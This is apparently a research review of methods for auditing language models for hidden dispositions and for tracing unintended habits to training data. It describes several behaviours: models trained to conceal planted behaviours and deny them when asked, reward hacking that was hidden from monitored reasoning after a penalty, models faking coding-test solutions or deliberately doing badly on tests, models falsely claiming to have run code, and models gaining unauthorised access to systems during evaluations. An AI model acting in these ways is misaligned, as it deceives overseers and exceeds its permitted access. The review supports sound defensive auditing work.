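Filtering the data before training may not be enough. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference survived every dataset-level defence they tried, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

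Hu and colleagues look instead for a single description that explains the whole dataset. Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), is the one that recovered favourite animals from number lists. It assumes that a model with a hidden system prompt wrote the data and searches for that prompt.

This rests on their proof that, on average, no prompt predicts the teacher's replies better than the one that produced them. If the hidden prompt is s* and the auditor tries another prompt s on the same model, the average loss on those replies is

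L(s) = average over requests x of [ H(x) + KL(x, s) ]

H(x) is the entropy of the teacher's replies, a measure of their randomness. It does not depend on which prompt the auditor tries. KL(x, s) measures how much the reply probabilities under s differ from those under s*. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the hidden prompt makes the model continue a list with 5 in 60% of cases and with 7 in the other 40%. The average loss under that prompt is 0.673, compared with 0.693 under a prompt that makes both numbers equally likely. Averaging over thousands of lists could reveal this gap, which is too small to detect from one list.

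Hu and colleagues also show that, under idealised conditions, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so only the hidden prompt reaches the minimum. This doesn't tell an auditor how to find it among all possible texts. SALVE searches for an approximation in three steps:

1. **Fit a soft prompt.** A model turns each token of a system prompt into a vector. SALVE replaces the system prompt with 128 vectors that need not correspond to any real tokens, and adjusts them by gradient descent to make the replies in the dataset more probable. The model's weights stay fixed.
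2. **Verbalize it.** The fitted vectors are unreadable, and replacing each with the nearest real token gives mostly nonsense. SALVE therefore leaves them in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. **Refine the words by beam search.** The model sometimes answers with something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant". To avoid this, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best prompts so far. It tries all 64 results as ordinary system prompts, measures their loss on 256 training examples and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds it returns the prompt with the lowest loss.

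Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number lists from each of four teacher models, which favoured cats, dogs, eagles and owls respectively. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One recovered prompt described "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". When used as system prompts, the recovered prompts made the model name the animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% for the real prompts and 5% for Qwen's default prompt.

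None of seven other search methods named the animal in any run. In one, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly proposed new prompts based on the scores of earlier ones, and it produced readable but generic text. Others lowered the loss considerably with gibberish, from which an auditor would have learned nothing. But LARGO, an older method that also verbalizes a soft prompt, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. When SALVE chose the best of many complete answers instead of using beam search, it again succeeded in 18. Most of the success on these lists therefore came from verbalizing the soft prompt.

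Real datasets usually mix material from several sources, so the researchers diluted the lists with numbers that carried no preference. SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to favour it. This suggests that the method detects preferences strong enough to affect the student.

SALVE's assumption of a hidden prompt matters more. When a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but chose another prompt that fitted the data better, so a more thorough search would not have helped. Hadley and Gultepe found another possible clue in data from a steered teacher, a correlation between the original model's average gradient on the lists and the teacher's steering vector. An auditor would not have that vector but could compare the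 gradient with vectors for many candidate concepts.

SALVE also needs a suitable model whose gradients the auditor can compute. The experiments with numbers always used the model that had written the lists, but the method worked on several unrelated models when the data were preference pairs selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training might change behaviour. For almost every model, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess, while prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

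Some of those prompts contained invented details. One correctly described flattering people but also included a warning that the assistant was "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor who did not know the dataset's real effect could have wasted time investigating the claim about carbs. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect, and they note that one prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. A harmless-looking prompt is therefore weak evidence that a large and varied dataset is safe.

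### Comparing internal activity before and after fine-tuning

If the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning as well as the finished one, the difference between them can show what training changed, even without the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

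δ = average of [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

where h is the internal activity at a middle layer. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, yet δ often represented the subject of that data.

They used two methods to turn δ into words. The first inserts δ into the model and records which tokens the model predicts. For a student model that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers ordinary requests. With δ added, the same student responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about "a cozy cat coffee".

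To test whether this would help someone who did not know the answer, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. It investigated 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts. Others were trained on bad advice, number lists or a game of hiding a secret word. The agent identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activity differences did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. For finer details, the success rates were 30% with the activity differences and 1% without them.

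The first agent identified the cat student's preference without prompting it, but this was the only subliminal student in the test. Hadley and Gultepe examined how fine-tuning had changed the activity of their own students. The words closest to the change named the animal when a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, but were mostly unrelated, such as "loneliness" and "Question", when a system prompt had created it. They used number lists instead of web text and a different way of finding the words, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until someone tests more students in both ways, the cat result shows that the method can reveal a subliminal preference but not how often it will.

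An auditor may not need the exact version of the model from just before fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues instead used the earlier pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to chat, the agent did about as well on models trained on false facts.

### Reading the change in the weights

Auditors can also compare the weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe how it had changed, an early form of trained self-report. They made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each making the model refer to a particular topic when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these updates, along with the right answers, and tested it on the other 100.

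Another language model scored each description from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the real topic. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model what topic it had been trained on. The adapter didn't need the code, and it did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training.

The adapter worked only on the kind of change it had learned to describe. It scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on the hidden topics. As in the self-report experiments, triggers were much harder to recover than behaviours. A version trained to report the secret codes found none in 100 attempts on any of five models.

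Amjith and colleagues read subliminal traits from the LoRA update without training an interpreter. Their method, the weight lens, estimates a direction in the original model's internal activity for each of 12,688 English words. For "cat", it takes the average activity at the end of phrases such as "This is a cat" and subtracts the average for the other words. It then scores each word w by

s(w) = Σ ‖τᵀ ΔW‖²

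Here τ is the word's direction, scaled to length 1, and ΔW is the change that training made to one weight matrix. The sum covers the matrices that add to the model's internal activity. A high score means that these changes push the activity along the word's direction or directly against it.

As an invented example, suppose ΔW has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 1), and the directions for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score for "cat" is 3² + 4² = 25 and the score for "dog" is 0² + 1² = 1, so the auditor's first guess is cats.

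The researchers tested 30 students trained on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal or colour. The weight lens ranked the teacher's favourite first among all the words for 24 students and in the top ten for every one. Most of the misses were close. "Kitten" ranked first for the students whose teachers favoured cats, and "turquoise" for one whose teacher favoured teal. When the choice was limited to 30 animals or colours, the weight lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the options by each student's probability of naming them as its favourite did so for at most 17.

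Some word always ranks first, even for a student whose teacher had no favourite. To test whether a student had a trait at all, Amjith and colleagues compared its scores with those of ten students whose teachers had no favourite. A threshold that detected 90% of the students with a trait produced no false alarms among these ten. An auditor would need similar controls, made by fine-tuning several copies of the original model on comparable neutral data.

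Traits were harder to identify in students whose teachers hated something. These students' top words were mostly negative, such as "coward" or "stressful", and the hated animal or colour never reached the top ten. A modified version of the method, which repeatedly removed the direction of the top word and ranked the rest again, found the hated thing for 10 of 19 students. Every trait in these tests has a short name. A trait without one, such as a tendency to write insecure code only in certain conversations, might not stand out in a list of words.

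### Whether laboratory models are too easy

Minder and colleagues treat their success partly as a warning about the models they tested. In a narrow dataset, every example shares a subject or a style, so a model can lower its loss by always representing that shared feature, even when it reads unrelated text. When the researchers removed the direction δ from the fine-tuned models, all of them predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three also predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that they had overfitted.

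Mixing other text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of false-fact documents and ordinary web text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, a grade it could earn just by naming the broad subject. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain its weaker trace. The other models kept more of them. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

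Mixing in other examples does not always weaken a disposition, as Clarke and colleagues found with bird names. Their model's 19th-century persona depended on the user's name, so a comparison on web text might miss it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model with a planted behaviour should also keep its general abilities. It reviews earlier work and finds that studies always reported how often the behaviour appeared, but seldom checked general chat ability or whether the internal activity still looked natural. The success rates for comparing models are therefore best read as results for narrow fine-tuning, and they probably overstate how well the comparisons would work after ordinary training.

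### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the program that scored its answers. They then asked four teams of people to investigate the model without telling them about the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model and did not see the data. According to Goel and colleagues, the teams were not allowed access to the original model, so they could not have used the comparisons described above.

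The result fits the idea that auditors need more than chat access to a model, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game in which auditors who could only query the models similarly failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent instead. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different behaviours planted across them. One behaviour is praising all work by Anthropic researchers while treating other people normally, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

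To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of good concealment, and a stronger one also penalised confessions.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and write its system prompt. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text, without the usual conversation formatting.

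That tool does not inspect the model's internal activity, but most chat services do not let customers remove the formatting. An outside auditor would therefore usually need the weights or special access from the provider.

Tools that did inspect internal activity were less useful. On the document-trained models with milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. In one case, a tool showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint that the model was faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent did not work out the behaviour from this evidence.

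The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment training, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Document-trained models also confessed more readily. A likely reason is that their training data described the behaviour in words, which they could repeat. The datasets also differed in size and format, so this may not be the whole explanation.

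AuditBench is easier than a real audit in some ways. The agent knows that there is a planted behaviour to find, and every model has one, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. Other tests give stronger hints. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors know to look for a biased preference, but not what the preference is for. On the other hand, a stronger investigator would probably make better use of AuditBench's tools than Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed. None of the tools compared the model with the original or examined its training data, so the benchmark does not test the methods that did best on number lists.

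### Testing a suspicion by training the model further

An auditor with only the final weights can still look for a difference in how quickly the model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small, random part of a LoRA adapter. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, this small change may be enough to bring it out everywhere. They measure

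R = (score after training a fraction of the adapter) / (score after training all of it)

Suppose a judge rates the strength of the behaviour at 32 after limited training and 50 after full training. R is then 0.64.

Limited fine-tuning was first tested on five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said nobody would review the answers. Ten attempts to provoke the behaviour without that trigger failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished them, even though its training examples did not contain the trigger either. The method also separated seven Qwen versions of AuditBench models from the original Qwen. In these tests, the training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that criticised laws on AI, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment.

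Comparing behaviours within one model removes the need for a control model. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. With 5% of the adapter trained, R was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to provoke. The habit of making false claims came from the developer's own training and was not planted for an experiment, so the result partly answers the objection about laboratory models.

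If the trainable part is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between them disappears. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, so the method is better suited to checking for a suspected behaviour than to discovering an unknown one. Kane and colleagues chose the seven AuditBench models partly because those models showed their behaviours clearly, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

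### What auditors have achieved with each kind of access

The table gives the best evidence for each kind of access. The percentages come from different models and tasks, so the differences between rows don't measure how much each kind of access adds.

| Access | What has worked | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | An agent named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of AuditBench runs. | It often missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations. |
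| Final weights | Continuing plain text raised the AuditBench rate to 58.0%. Limited fine-tuning picked out a naturally occurring habit in Qwen. | Plain text helped mainly with models trained on documents. Limited fine-tuning requires a good guess at the behaviour. |
| Weights before and after fine-tuning | Activity differences revealed the broad purpose of fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The weight lens ranked the trait in the top ten words for all 30 students of teachers that loved something. | Mixed training data can hide the activity differences. The weight lens has worked mostly on simple preferences. |
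| Training data and a suitable model | SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Retraining without suspected examples can then test whether they matter. | SALVE succeeded in only 22 of 108 runs when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt. |

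## Evidence from real training pipelines

Researchers planted most of the dispositions in these experiments, so they knew roughly what to look for. Developers sometimes have to explain a habit that nobody intended, in a model trained in several stages on data from many sources. A few of these investigations are public.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff began checking for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

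The habit became much more obvious a few months later with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

OpenAI compared answers the model wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as the words became more common with that prompt, they became more common without it by nearly the same proportion.

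OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's answers, and fine-tuning on some of those answers made them more common still. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

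The evidence that the reward caused the goblin habit is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI describes no experiment that repeated the training without that reward. Zhao and colleagues showed that a goblin habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others, but they used supervised fine-tuning on small open models. As a possible remedy, they tested a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour in a chosen persona close to what it was before. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried.

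Filtering out the creature words may not prevent a model from learning the habit of using them, because subliminal learning can pass on a preference through data that contains no mention of it. If GPT-5.5 shares a base with the models that wrote some of its training data, it could have picked up part of the habit even from replies without goblins. OpenAI could test this by training one copy of a model on goblin-free replies from a goblin-prone model, and another on replies from a model without the habit.

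### A habit from 250 questions

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced habits that are harder to search for than mentions of goblins in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. A language model wrote ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each reply in the fine-tuning data. When Tülu 3 gave a strange answer, the researchers found the 1,000 training replies that best matched the fault and counted which features their prompts shared.

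Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary questions with computer code if they used elaborate vocabulary. Nobody had intended to teach it this behaviour. Of the 1,000 matching examples, 831 had prompts in very formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

Murray and colleagues asked Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and it replied that he didn't. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in questions of the same form, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model rejected fewer true claims when they retrained it either without these examples or with added examples that accepted true claims.

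So the habit came partly from what the dataset lacked. An attribution method that ranks existing examples can find the question about Watt but not the missing questions about real inventors. The retraining covered only supervised fine-tuning, and preliminary tests suggested that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen such habits.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), provides the most thorough check by retraining. They studied OLMo 2 7B, another Ai2 model, before and after training on 378,000 preference pairs. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request added "no more than 50 words", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied in 95% of its answers. Xiao and Aranguri had come across this behaviour in a public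 collection of real user conversations.

They collected 150 prompts on which only the later version complied. Using the earlier version's internal activity a, they computed

b = average of [a(later version's reply) − a(earlier version's reply)]

score of a pair = cosine similarity of b and [a(preferred reply) − a(rejected reply)]

A pair scores high when its preferred reply differs from its rejected one in much the same way as the model's new behaviour differs from its old. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Scoring the whole dataset took about 12 GPU hours and cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge.

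Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%, more than either of the other methods did. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced the model's mathematical ability. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

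The largest reduction, 84%, came from filtering by which model had written each reply. Twenty models had contributed, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair containing a reply from any of the four that seemed most responsible. If all twenty had contributed equally, this would remove more than a third of the data, so comparing it with the 8% filter is unfair. Different scoring methods also picked different sets of four models.

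Goodfire reports that preference training on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs for later OLMo models, improved general performance but weakened resistance to certain harmful requests. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. They predicted how its values would change during preference training from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

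Other habits have been harder to trace. In experiments on a simplified version of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, researchers scored about 25,000 examples for habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retraining usually reduced a habit no more than removing random examples did. Many of the habits appeared even after training on coding problems alone, perhaps because the model had learned them earlier and almost any fine-tuning would bring them out. The main exception was refusal, which is also the behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri traced. Their result may therefore not extend to habits that originated outside the data being examined.

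### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Training can also hide a behaviour from developers who are looking for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task). Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The measurements come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

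During that run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. A developer who only counted those words would have thought the model had improved a lot. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

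Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused their decline in the first run. This comparison is better evidence than OpenAI has about the goblins, although the two runs may differ in other ways.

The error also matters for self-report, because training had rewarded reasoning that left out the model's shortcuts, which made the reasoning less informative about them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes a related argument about another company, warning that penalising cheating that developers can see may push a model towards cheating they are more likely to miss.

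### Habits that nobody noticed

These cases are a biased sample, because an investigation starts only after someone has noticed a habit. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose training gives a model 100 unintended habits, and the developer notices ten and finds the cause of eight. The developer's success rate would look like 80%, but it would have explained only 8% of the habits.

A slight tendency to recommend one supplier over another could pass unnoticed in millions of conversations, whereas goblins are memorable and an answer that denies a true fact is easy to recognise as wrong. In most published cases, a person can see the problem in the training data once a search has found the right examples. These cases provide little evidence about whether a developer could trace a habit that came from data like the owl-loving teacher's number lists.

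A developer's tests can miss even serious habits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after such incidents and named their training environments as a source of the problem. This identifies a broad kind of training, much less specific than the 250 questions about inventions.

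### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers could trace habits in Tülu 3 and OLMo because Ai2 had released the training data and intermediate versions of the models. Ai2 points out that this let them change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with an official checkpoint. Closed models don't allow this. By chatting with Claude Haiku 4.5, Murray and colleagues found that it would reject the sum 5 + 8 = 13 and then present the same sum as correct, but they could trace such habits to specific data only in Tülu 3.

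For most commercial models, the public gets at best a summary of the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish one. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers report the approximate size of the data, how they dealt with copyright and illegal content, and the main sources, such as public and licensed datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, larger providers must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.

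In the template, the provider also states whether it trained the model on AI-generated data and, if so, which models on the market produced that data. It gives some information about any other models that produced it, including the provider's own unreleased ones. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but contains no individual examples. An auditor could learn from the summary that a company used synthetic data, but couldn't search that data for mentions of goblins or retrain the model without part of it.

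Under the same law, providers must keep more detailed technical documentation, including where the data came from and how they selected it. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but outside auditors have no general right to see it. A California law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model wrote it. None of these rules requires a record of which model wrote each example.

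### Why the author of the data matters

Such a record would help an auditor judge the risk of subliminal learning, since traits pass most easily between models that share a base. If a company trained its new model on output from its previous model, the auditor could test the new model for the previous model's known habits. The auditor could also use the model that wrote the data to search for a hidden system prompt, as SALVE did with the number lists.

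The product name alone may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other. A useful record would also identify the checkpoint and include the system prompt, which was the only source of the teacher's preference for owls.

An auditor would need to know which model selected the data as well as which models wrote it. For OLMo 2, twenty models wrote candidate replies, GPT-4o graded them, and the reply with the highest grade became the preferred one. The four models that Xiao and Aranguri removed had written replies that encouraged harmful compliance, but GPT-4o's grades determined which replies the training favoured.
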